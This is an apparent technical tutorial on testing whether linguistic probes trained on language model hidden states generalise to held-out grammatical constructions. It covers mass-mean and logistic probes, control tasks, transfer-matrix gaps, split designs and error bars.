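# Out-of-distribution generalisation testing for linguistic probes

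## What a linguistic probe is and why it is tested on unfamiliar constructions

A linguistic probe is a small classifier that predicts a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is the subject of its clause, from the internal activations of a language model. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the model itself unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to about 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict properties of words. Probes often do well on new sentences that resemble their training sentences, but this success can come from cues that have little to do with the property. Out-of-distribution testing therefore applies the probe to sentence patterns that its training data did not contain.

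### Hidden states and the classifiers that read them

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. BERT, a much-studied Google model from 2018, splits "queen's" into "queen" and "'s". Almost all modern models use a design called the Transformer, and the most common kind learns language by predicting the next word of a text (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). BERT instead learns by filling in blanks within a sentence.

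A language model first represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model mixes in information from other tokens. The token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Older word-vector systems gave a word the same vector in every sentence, but a hidden state depends on context, so the one for "tiger" can differ according to whether the tiger punches or is punched. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used models of quite different sizes. Their BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, while their Llama 2 has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. Most recent models process text from left to right, so a word's hidden state contains nothing about the words after it. Researchers who want a vector for the whole sentence therefore use the hidden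 state of the last token, usually the full stop.

To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, saves the hidden states at one layer, and fits a classifier that maps each saved vector to its label. The researcher then runs other sentences through the model and counts how often the classifier's label is right. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) froze BERT's weights so that their classifier could recover only information that the hidden states already contained in an easily retrievable form. They also trained a separate probe for every layer to see where in the model the information appears.

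The commonest probe is logistic regression. Write $h$ for a hidden state and $y$ for its label, 1 or 0. The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i [y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)]$, which grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The probe predicts 1 when $p_i$ is above one half.

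The mass-mean probe needs no search at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed it for telling true statements from false ones. It averages the hidden states of each class and takes the difference as its direction:

$$\theta=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}h)$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were $(1,\,0.5)$ for grammatical sentences and $(-1,\,-0.5)$ for ungrammatical ones. Then $\theta=(2,\,1)$. A new sentence at $(0.5,\,-0.4)$ scores $1.0-0.4=0.6$, which is positive, so the probe labels it grammatical. The formula has no constant $b$, so researchers first subtract the average hidden state from all the data. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted mass-mean probes to 25 models. They subtracted a separate average for each final token, so that whether a sentence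 ended in a question mark or a full stop could not affect the result.

Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, $\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each class. The correction tilts the boundary to allow for other features that vary in the data. They apply it only when the test and training sentences come from the same dataset.

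### Constructions, phenomena and minimal pairs

A construction is a sentence pattern with its own grammar, such as the passive "The panther was punched by the tiger". A phenomenon is a group of constructions that test one grammatical rule. In subject-verb agreement, for example, the verb must match its subject in a plain statement, in a question, and across an intervening phrase, as in "The bear by the trees eats". A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small way that makes only one of them grammatical, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

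BLiMP, a widely used English collection, has 67 datasets of minimal pairs with 2,000 sentences in each. The sentences in a pair share a topic and nearly all their words, so a probe cannot separate the classes by subject matter, but other cues can remain. If all the training pairs resembled the one about dogs, a probe could do well by detecting a plural noun immediately followed by a verb in *-s*, which would not help on sentences where other words separate the noun and verb.

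### Why high accuracy on familiar constructions is ambiguous

A probe might be trained only on active sentences like "The tiger punched the panther", with subjects labelled 1 and objects labelled 0. In every sentence, the subject is also the first noun and the agent, the one who acts. A probe that responds to any of these three properties will have perfect within-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new sentences of the constructions in its training data. These properties do not always coincide in other constructions, so testing on those can show which property the probe responds to.

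| Sentence | First noun | Subject of "punch" | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. (active) | tiger | tiger | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. (passive) | tiger | tiger | panther |
| It was the panther that the tiger punched. (cleft) | panther | tiger | tiger |

In a passive sentence, the grammatical subject still comes first but the agent does not, so passives can show whether a probe detects agenthood or only position. For a probe of subjecthood, the informative test is a cleft in which the object comes first. The construction a researcher should hold out therefore depends on the property being probed and the cue the probe is suspected of using instead.

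A little algebra shows what can go wrong. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a subject and $-1$ for an object, and let $q$ be $+1$ for the earlier noun and $-1$ for the later one. Suppose that, noise aside, a noun's hidden state is $h=s\,a+q\,b$, where the vector $a$ encodes role and the vector $b$ encodes position. In active sentences $s$ and $q$ always agree, so a mass-mean probe ends up with the direction $\theta=2(a+b)$ and labels every noun correctly. In the cleft $q=-s$, and the score becomes

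$$\theta^{\top}h=2s\,(a+b)^{\top}(a-b)=2s\,(\lVert a\rVert^{2}-\lVert b\rVert^{2})$$

The sign is right only if $a$ is longer than the position component $b$. If $b$ is longer, the probe gets every cleft wrong, even though the hidden states fully encode the role. If the training set had contained equal numbers of actives and clefts, position would have averaged out, leaving $\theta=2a$. Logistic regression doesn't solve the problem, because nothing in the active sentences distinguishes role from position.

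Lin and colleagues trained probes to find the subject noun in 40,000 artificial sentences such as "the bee can sting the boy", where the subject was always the first noun. The probes were nearly perfect at every layer on new sentences of the same sort. The researchers then tested them on sentences where the subject was the second noun. With compounds ("the queen bee can sting"), probes on the later layers of the smaller BERT model stayed close to perfect, while probes on the larger model fell below 50% and, when wrong, picked the object. With possessives ("the queen's bee can sting"), the probes did poorly on both models. The researchers suspected the cause was the token "'s", which can also be short for "is" and so make "queen" look like the subject of a verb. Probes with near-perfect within-distribution accuracy thus ranged from near-perfect to worse than guessing on the new constructions.

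A probe can also rely on word meaning. In ordinary text chefs chop onions, so a probe can guess from the noun alone that "chef" is the subject. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on ordinary text and tested them separately on nouns in unexpected roles, as in "The onion chopped the chef". Average accuracy was high at every layer because most nouns in any corpus are in expected roles. When the roles were unexpected, probes on early layers mostly followed word meaning, and only probes on higher layers classified the nouns accurately.

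A classifier can also combine cues. Denning and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell that two sentences assign the same roles. They point out that, for simple actives and passives, it could judge the meanings to be the same if the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by". They therefore wrote sentences in 12 structures, mixing actives, passives and clefts so that no single shortcut would work for all of them, and tested each classifier on structures missing from its training set. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) removes the position cue from the training data. Its sentences come in families of four that cross role with position, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". The doctor is the agent once in first position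 and once in second, and the patient once in each, so position alone does not predict role.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An earlier worry about probes concerned the classifier itself. A powerful classifier with plenty of training data might memorise the answers. It could, for instance, store the fact that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), without drawing on anything the model encodes about the word's role in its sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a part-of-speech tag at random, one of 45, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between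 the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the linguistic task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate, but the network had far more capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

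Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that the control task is too unlike language. They pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed tag in the control task, where the best possible solver only memorises. Belinkov adds that the idea suits properties of words, but that it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences.

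A more serious limitation for tests across constructions is that selectivity measures the probe's capacity and does not detect cues in the data. The probe that responds to position is an example. Position information is present in the model's hidden states and is not an artefact of the classifier. Lin and colleagues could identify the second to ninth tokens of a sentence almost perfectly from BERT's first three layers. A linear probe that picks up position will label subjects correctly in active sentences but do badly on random word tags, which position does not predict. Its selectivity will therefore be high, even though it will fail on clefts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property. That inference is unreliable wherever the property and a simpler feature coincide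 in the training sentences.

A second control, a classifier that uses only surface cues, can catch some of these cases. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies probes that detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, calls for randomised labels and also for the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. For a linguistic probe, the equivalent would be a classifier that uses only word order and word identity. This control depends on the researcher thinking of the right cue, whereas testing on a held-out construction can expose a cue that nobody had listed.

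### Decodable, coded alike, used

Probe studies bear on three separate questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

A property counts as decodable if a probe predicts it accurately, with suitable controls, on data from the same distribution as the probe's training data. For example, Dawlah and colleagues recovered agent and patient roles with near-perfect accuracy from the hidden states of three recent Qwen and Gemma models. Their test sentences used new noun pairs but the same constructions as the training sentences.

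Out-of-form accuracy, the accuracy on constructions absent from training, is meant to measure whether the model encodes the property the same way across constructions. A property can be decodable in each of two constructions and still lie along a different direction in each. Marks and Tegmark found a clear example outside grammar, in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The hidden states of true and false statements separated cleanly both for "x is larger than y" and for "x is smaller than y", but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions agreed.

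Belinkov stresses that a probe, which is trained separately from the model, shows only a correlation. To test whether the model causally relies on the property when it predicts words, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see whether the model's output changes.

The evidence on all three comes from a narrow range of languages, models and phenomena. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, systematically reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer models, with a cut-off in July 2025. English was the only language in 69% of them. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and BERT alone for 30%. Parts of speech, agreement and sentence structure have been studied far more than pronoun binding, negation, ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies (the link between "what" and the missing object in "what the waiters find"). About 62% of the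 articles cover a single category of phenomena. The number of studies that probed BERT-like models also fell, from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023. Most probing work used natural text rather than controlled sentences, and in natural text a word's position and meaning usually match its role.

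## How to build a test on held-out constructions

A held-out construction is new to the probe, but the language model's training text will usually have contained it. The test result depends heavily on what else differs between the probe's training and test sentences, such as their vocabulary, length and source dataset.

### Six kinds of split

Suppose a researcher trains a grammaticality probe on pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", some with singular and some with plural subjects. The table lists six ways to choose the test sentences, ordered roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

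| What is new | Example of a test pair | Shortcut removed | Shortcut left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | These dogs like / likes to run | Memorised sentences | Memorised word pairs, such as "dogs likes" |
| Words | These girls hope / hopes to sing | Memorised words | A mismatch between neighbouring noun and verb |
| Construction | The dogs near the fence like / likes to jump | Reliance on neighbouring words | Number mismatch, a sign of only one kind of error |
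| Phenomenon | Nobody / Somebody has ever jumped | Number mismatch | Vocabulary and templates of one benchmark |
| Dataset | Examples from linguistics papers | Habits of one benchmark | Cues common to English sentences |
| Language | Die Hunde bellen / bellt ("the dogs bark") | English words and word order | The low probability of most ungrammatical sentences |

A random split tests a probe only on new sentences that closely resemble the training ones. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making harder splits, illustrates the problem with an artificial dataset. The same type of classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five splits designed to make the test data unlike the training data.

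For a test on new words, the researcher removes from the training set every sentence that contains the chosen words. This matters most when a probe can get the answer from one word. In "John promised Mary to leave", for example, the verb "promised" is enough to identify John as the one leaving. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) held out one such verb at a time in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, and only the largest of their seven models passed the test on sentences of this type.

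Changing the construction usually changes the words too, so a careful study tests the two changes separately. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, though they studied a circuit (a small set of model components that together do a job) rather than a probe. They found the circuit using sentences like "The key to the cabinet is", where a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb form in these sentences. The figure was 86% with a subject relative clause between subject and verb, 76% with an object relative clause, 67% with nothing between them, and 73% in natural sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, but it failed when the researchers appended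 an adverb to the template. The simplest of the four constructions gave the lowest figure, and an added adverb disrupted the circuit more than a relative clause did, so it is hard to guess in advance which changes of form will matter.

Testing on a new phenomenon makes sense only if the label applies across phenomena. Subjecthood, for example, has no obvious counterpart in the rules for "ever". Grammaticality does apply across phenomena, so Li and Kim could train probes on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and test them on all 40. Even a grammaticality probe that succeeds on every phenomenon might be detecting improbable sentences, since models usually give ungrammatical sentences lower probability. Li and Kim checked for this by reversing the usual pattern in the training data, drawing the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth.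 A probe that relied on probability should then have failed, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model.

Tests on new datasets and languages need a baseline from within each dataset or language. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) identifies the 1% of a model's units that respond most to a BLiMP phenomenon and measures how many of them the same method selects on other collections of sentences. It compares this overlap with the overlap between samples from the same collection, because even those samples will not select exactly the same units. Similarly, before testing English-trained probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin, Li and Kim confirmed that probes trained within each language worked there. Otherwise, a failure on Hebrew could simply mean that the model encodes little about Hebrew grammar.

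The order of the table is only approximate. For example, a new dataset that uses the training construction with different nouns is an easier test than a new construction from the old dataset. A study should therefore list everything that differs between its training and test sentences, rather than just label the test "out of distribution".

### Training on one construction or on all but one

In single-source training, the researcher fits a probe to one construction and tests it on each of the others. This shows which pairs of constructions share a code that the probe can find from one of them alone. In leave-one-construction-out training, the researcher fits the probe to all the constructions except one, then tests it on that one. This shows whether a probe trained on varied constructions finds a common code that also fits the held-out construction.

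The two designs can give different answers about the same model. Suppose that a sentence of construction $k$ with label $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, has the hidden state

$$h=s\,(a+c_k)+\varepsilon$$

The vector $a$ encodes the label in the same way everywhere, $c_k$ encodes it in a way peculiar to construction $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let $a$ and all the $c_k$ be perpendicular to one another, and let every $c_k$ have the same length $\lVert c\rVert$. A mass-mean probe trained on equal numbers of sentences from $K$ constructions has the direction

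$$\theta=2\Big(a+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k\Big)$$

On a construction outside the training set, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^{2}+\lVert c\rVert^{2}/K}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. As $K$ grows, the peculiar parts average out and the probe's direction approaches that of $a$. The next table gives the accuracies when each $c_k$ has length 2 and $a$ has either length 1 or length 0.

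| Training set | Test set | Shared code ($\lVert a\rVert=1$) | No shared code ($\lVert a\rVert=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New sentences of A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A | B | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Four constructions, including A | New sentences of A | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Four constructions, excluding B | B | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With a shared code, varied training raises accuracy on B from 0.67 to 0.76, although the model is unchanged. The probe trained on A alone puts most of its weight on the part specific to A, which only adds noise when the test sentences come from B.

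The table also shows why a probe trained on every construction at once cannot establish that the constructions share a code. Even with no shared code, such a probe reaches 0.84 on new sentences of its training constructions, because its direction is a blend of four separate ones. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) held out one type of sentence at a time because their probe might otherwise have used one set of hidden units for sentences with adverbs and a different set for sentences with "only".

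In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used both designs on seven constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". They trained an intervention rather than a probe. The intervention finds a direction in the hidden states and alters the state along it to change the model's next word. In the leave-one-out tests, embedded questions ("I wonder what the lion ate") and relative clauses benefited least from training on the other constructions.

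The single-source tests distinguished the two constructions, although the previous result alone might suggest that both stand apart from the rest. Interventions trained on embedded questions worked fairly well on other constructions, while those trained on relative clauses did not, even though relative clauses were the most frequent of the seven in a reference corpus. Boguraev and colleagues call a construction a source if training on it helps with others, and a sink if training on others helps with it. Leave-one-out testing measures something close to whether a construction is a sink, but not whether it is a source.

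To compare the designs fairly, the researcher should train the leave-one-out probe and the single-source probe on the same total number of sentences. Otherwise the leave-one-out probe may do better only because it had more data. The researcher should also check the training set for constructions closely related to the held-out one. For example, leaving out clefts with animate nouns is a weak test if clefts with inanimate nouns remain.

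### The transfer matrix and its two gaps

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, deliberately tested probes on inputs harder than the training examples to find out whether the probes decode linguistic knowledge or depend on shallow features. Held-out constructions are often harder too, even when the researcher does not intend it, which makes a fall in accuracy hard to interpret. The probe may have learned something specific to its training construction, or the property may be hard to decode from the new construction however the probe is trained.

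A transfer matrix helps to separate these explanations. Each row is a training construction, each column is a test construction, and the cell holds the accuracy. The diagonal contains the within-distribution accuracies. Here is an invented example with two constructions:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Write $M_{AB}$ for the accuracy of a probe trained on A and tested on B. There are two ways to measure the loss:

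$$\text{source gap}=M_{AA}-M_{AB}=0.98-0.70=0.28$$

$$\text{target gap}=M_{BB}-M_{AB}=0.74-0.70=0.04$$

A probe trained on B itself, which sets the target ceiling, does only slightly better on B than the probe trained on the source construction, so the target gap is small even though the source gap suggests a serious failure. Both accuracies in the target gap come from the same test sentences, so B's difficulty affects them equally and only the training construction differs. The source gap compares accuracies on different test sentences, so it mixes the effect of the change in form with that of the change in difficulty. The target ceiling must be measured on B sentences that neither probe saw in training, and the two training sets must be the same size.

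Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, set out both measures for models that move between subject areas, such as from book reviews to airline reviews. The two are related by a simple identity:

$$\text{source gap}=\text{target gap}+(M_{AA}-M_{BB})$$

In the example, $0.28=0.04+0.24$, and the 0.24 reflects B's difficulty. For the probe trained on B and tested on A, the source gap is $0.74-0.93=-0.19$, which looks like an improvement. The target gap is $0.98-0.93=0.05$, a small loss that the source gap hid because A's test sentences are easier. Across more than 14,000 shifts in seven language tasks, Calderon and colleagues found that large source gaps were often due to a harder subject area.

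The two gaps have the same average over all the off-diagonal cells of a full matrix, because every construction serves equally often as source and target. In the example, both average 0.045. The choice between them matters when a study reports only selected cells or tests only on one difficult construction.

A probe can show a target gap even when it has found the shared code exactly, because the ceiling may depend on cues specific to the target. In the shared-code model above, a probe trained on B reaches 0.99 on B, while a probe that used only the shared part $a$ would reach 0.84, a gap of 0.15. A small gap can also mislead, because the probe may be using a shortcut that both constructions share instead of a grammatical property.

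Constructions with different ceilings are easier to compare by the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the change of form:

$$\text{share retained}=\frac{M_{AB}-\text{chance}}{M_{BB}-\text{chance}}=\frac{0.70-0.50}{0.74-0.50}=0.83$$

When the probe is trained on B and tested on A, the share is $0.43/0.48$, or 0.90. Chance here means the accuracy of an uninformed procedure on the same test set. One way to estimate it is to train the same kind of probe on shuffled training labels, as Li and Kim did.

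The share becomes unstable when the target ceiling is close to chance. With a ceiling of 0.53 and chance at 0.50, an out-of-form accuracy of 0.52 gives a share of 0.67, and 0.54 gives 1.33. On 200 independent test sentences, an accuracy near one half has a standard error of about 0.035, which is larger than the share's denominator of 0.03. The share is worth reporting only when the ceiling exceeds chance by several standard errors, and the raw accuracies should always accompany it. A clearly negative share can still be informative, because a probe that labels every cleft wrongly has learned a direction that encodes something about clefts, but with the sign reversed.

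Boguraev and colleagues' normalisation compares an intervention's effect on a new construction with its effect on the training constructions, so it resembles the source gap. A construction could therefore look like a poor sink because the model's predictions on it are hard to alter by any means. A target-based measure would instead divide by the effect of an intervention trained on the new construction.

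### Crossing new words with new constructions

If the held-out construction also contains new nouns and verbs, a single accuracy cannot show which change did the damage. A two-by-two design varies them independently. The researcher divides the nouns and verbs into two lists, writes sentences of both constructions from both lists, and trains the probe on one construction with one list. The test then has four cells. These invented figures are for a probe that identifies the agent:

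| | Actives (training construction) | Passives (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Training words | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| New words | 0.96 | 0.62 |

New words lower the probe's score by only 0.02 in actives but by 0.23 in passives. Much of the probe's success on passives depends on familiar words, perhaps because some nouns were agents more often than others in training. A test that used only training words would have given a respectable score of 0.85 on passives. To compute target gaps, the researcher also needs to train two probes on passives and test one with familiar words and the other with new ones. Their scores are the ceilings for passives.

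Boguraev and colleagues crossed construction with animacy. Changing animacy in their sentences turns "who" into "what" but should not change the structure. Transfer was weaker when animacy differed, even for constructions in the training set. At three of the four positions they tested, the two factors also had a positive interaction, meaning that a match in animacy helped more for those constructions. Linguists would not usually treat animacy as part of the grammar of these sentences, and a design that varied only the construction would have missed its effect.

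Changing the vocabulary can't remove words that a construction requires. An English passive with an agent, for example, needs "by". The researcher can instead add "by" to active sentences, as in "The tiger punched the panther by the lake".

Sentence length also needs to be controlled. "The tiger was punched by the panther" has seven words and "The tiger punched the panther" has five, so hidden states at the last word may differ only because of the word's position. Adding "last week" to the active sentence makes the word counts equal, though the researcher should count tokens rather than words. When exact matching is impossible, the researcher can account for the difference in the analysis. For each pair of BLiMP datasets, Li and Kim calculated how far the length distributions differed, what percentage of the words they shared and how similar the hidden states were. All three were related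 to probe accuracy, but accuracy stayed well above the shuffled-label level after a regression removed their contribution.

Each construction should contain both labels in equal numbers. If 80% of the passives in a training set are grammatical but only 20% of the actives are, a probe can score 80% by recognising passives. In an extreme case described by Lu and colleagues, the subject is the one who acts in every "promised" sentence, so a probe trained only on these sentences would encounter one label and score perfectly, even at a layer where the model had computed nothing about the structure. They trained on a mixture that included "told" sentences, where the object is the one who acts, and separated the two types only when reporting the results.

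The members of a minimal pair must also stay on the same side of the split. If "These dogs like to jump" is in the training set and "These dogs likes to jump" is in the test set, their hidden states are nearly identical but their labels are opposite. Training on the first sentence shifts the probe towards labelling anything about dogs and jumping "grammatical", which biases it towards the wrong answer on the second. A probe with no real information about grammaticality can therefore score below chance. If both sentences are in the training set, their shared content cancels when a mass-mean probe subtracts one class average from the other.

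Larger families of related sentences also need to stay within one split. *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that need a broadly negative context. Most of its sentences come in sets of eight, which vary whether such a word is present, whether a licensor such as "not" or "whether" is present, and whether the word falls within the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence that the licensor governs. The researchers always put all eight sentences in the same split.

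### Controls

A bag-of-words baseline uses the words in a sentence but not their order. Warstadt and colleagues built one from GloVe, an older word-vector system, and compared it with BERT. The baseline was nearly perfect at detecting whether a sentence contained a polarity item or a licensor, so BERT's success on those two tasks is no evidence that it encodes structure. BERT did better than the baseline on scope, where word order matters. In a transfer test, the baseline should be trained on A and tested on B, just as the probe is. If word identity alone is enough to do well on B, the probe's success there shows little about grammar.

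Another control is to test the probe on the hidden state just before the two sentences of a pair differ in grammaticality. In "These dogs like" and "These dogs likes", this is the hidden state at "dogs". In a left-to-right model, that state does not depend on the verb that follows, so the probe should perform at chance. Li and Kim ran this test on the 40 BLiMP datasets that mark the critical word. Average accuracies ranged from 2.62 points below the shuffled-label level to 1.65 points above it. To allow for such noise, they counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled-label level by at least 5 points and passed a significance test. The control does not work for BERT, whose hidden state at "dogs" already contains information about the verb.

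Sometimes the label also predicts the next word. "I know who the man liked" can end there, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". A probe that appears to detect the displaced phrase may only detect that a full stop is likely. An unrelated task with the same answer words can test for this. Boguraev and colleagues used verbs, since "the man ran" can end there and "the man liked" needs an object, but neither has a displaced phrase. If the probe transfers to this task as well as it does to the target constructions, it is probably detecting the likely next word.

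Failed transfer also needs a control, because removing a construction may leave too little training data to teach the property. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) tests for this in hate-speech classifiers by setting aside a random 10% of the data before making any difficult split. Models trained on the most difficult split did badly on its test set, but on the 10% they scored about as well as models trained on a random split. Their training data had been informative enough, so the poor results came from the unusual test sentences. Similarly, a probe should be accurate on new sentences that use the training constructions.

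### Who decides what counts as a new construction

All these designs depend on a list of constructions, usually drawn up by linguists. Li and Kim note that a model may have nothing corresponding to BLiMP's phenomena, or may divide sentences differently. If it treats two listed constructions as one, holding out either tests little more than new sentences would. If it splits a listed construction in two, a test meant to be within-distribution may include a change of form. Linguists also disagree about how finely to divide sentences. Boguraev and colleagues count questions after "know" and questions after "wonder" as separate constructions, but another study could reasonably merge them.

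The alternative is to derive the categories from a model. Several of the methods collected in *Splytters* cluster the data and hold out whole clusters, without identifying what the members have in common. Such splits can expose weaknesses that no linguist had thought to test. But a cluster may mix several grammatical properties with topic or length, so a failure on it is hard to explain. Choosing a test set because its hidden states lie far from the training data is also somewhat circular, since poor accuracy is then partly a result of the selection.

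*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* combines the two approaches by starting from the linguists' phenomena and checking which ones use the same units in the model. A transfer matrix allows a similar check. If the target gaps between two constructions are close to zero in both directions, the probe results are no reason to count them separately, and the researcher can repeat the leave-one-out test with both held out together.

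Constructions can also differ by degrees. Boguraev and colleagues recorded whether each pair of constructions matched on four features, including the kind of displaced phrase and whether the verb phrase was inverted as in a question. Matches on all four were associated with stronger transfer at some positions in the sentence, and the type of word that introduces the construction mattered at every position. Listing the features a held-out construction shares with the training set gives a better idea of the test's difficulty than naming the construction does.

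## Cross-validation and error bars for probe accuracy

An error bar on a probe's accuracy shows how much the accuracy would typically vary if a researcher repeated the study, so it depends on what changes in the repeat. If the researcher keeps the trained probe and only draws new test sentences, the accuracy varies only because of the test sample. Training the probe on a new sample of sentences also changes its direction. A probe that starts from random weights may change with the random seed, even on the same data. A repeat with different constructions could give a very different accuracy, however many sentences each construction has.

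Claims about transfer are usually claims about constructions, but the easiest error bars to compute cover only sentences or seeds.

### The binomial standard error

Score each test sentence 1 if the probe labels it correctly and 0 if not. Suppose the probe has the same probability $p$ of being right on every sentence, independently of the others. A single score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add, so the number of correct labels among $n$ sentences has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ to get the accuracy divides its variance by $n^2$, which gives the standard error:

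$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. At an accuracy of 50%, the figures in percentage points are:

| Test sentences | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of items. For template sentences, this population is fairly concrete because it contains every sentence the template and its word lists can generate.

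The formula breaks down for small test sets and extreme accuracies. A probe that labels 48 of 48 sentences correctly has a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Ordinary bootstrap intervals had the same fault. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$ is

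$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 48 correct out of 48, it runs from 0.93 to 1.

A target gap compares two probes on the same test sentences, and the comparison can be more precise than either accuracy. Suppose a probe trained on construction B gets 296 of 400 B sentences right and a probe trained on A gets 280, a gap of 0.04. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a half-width of 0.062. But the probes will agree on most sentences, and those sentences are no evidence of which probe is better. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the difference in score on each item. If only the B-trained probe is right on 40 sentences and only the A-trained probe on 24, the half-width falls to 0.039, just small enough to exclude a gap of zero.

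### When sentences share a template

Sentences from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so each extra one adds less information than an independent sentence would. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency. It is roughly the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups. With $m$ sentences in every group, the variance of the average accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

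$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a test set has 2,000 sentences, 200 from each of ten templates, and the within-template correlation is 0.1, the design effect is $1+199\times0.1=20.9$. The 2,000 sentences then count as about 96 independent ones. At 50% accuracy, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 10 points, compared with 2.2 from the binomial formula. Writing more sentences from the same ten templates would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $10/0.1=100$.

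The correlation varies widely between kinds of data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 for a language model's answers to school maths problems built from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when the problems came from only ten templates. For programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from, the correlation was only about 0.04. A value borrowed from another kind of test is therefore a poor guide for a probe. The correlation may also be higher on held-out constructions than on familiar ones, because when a probe is right nearly everywhere, its accuracy varies little between templates.

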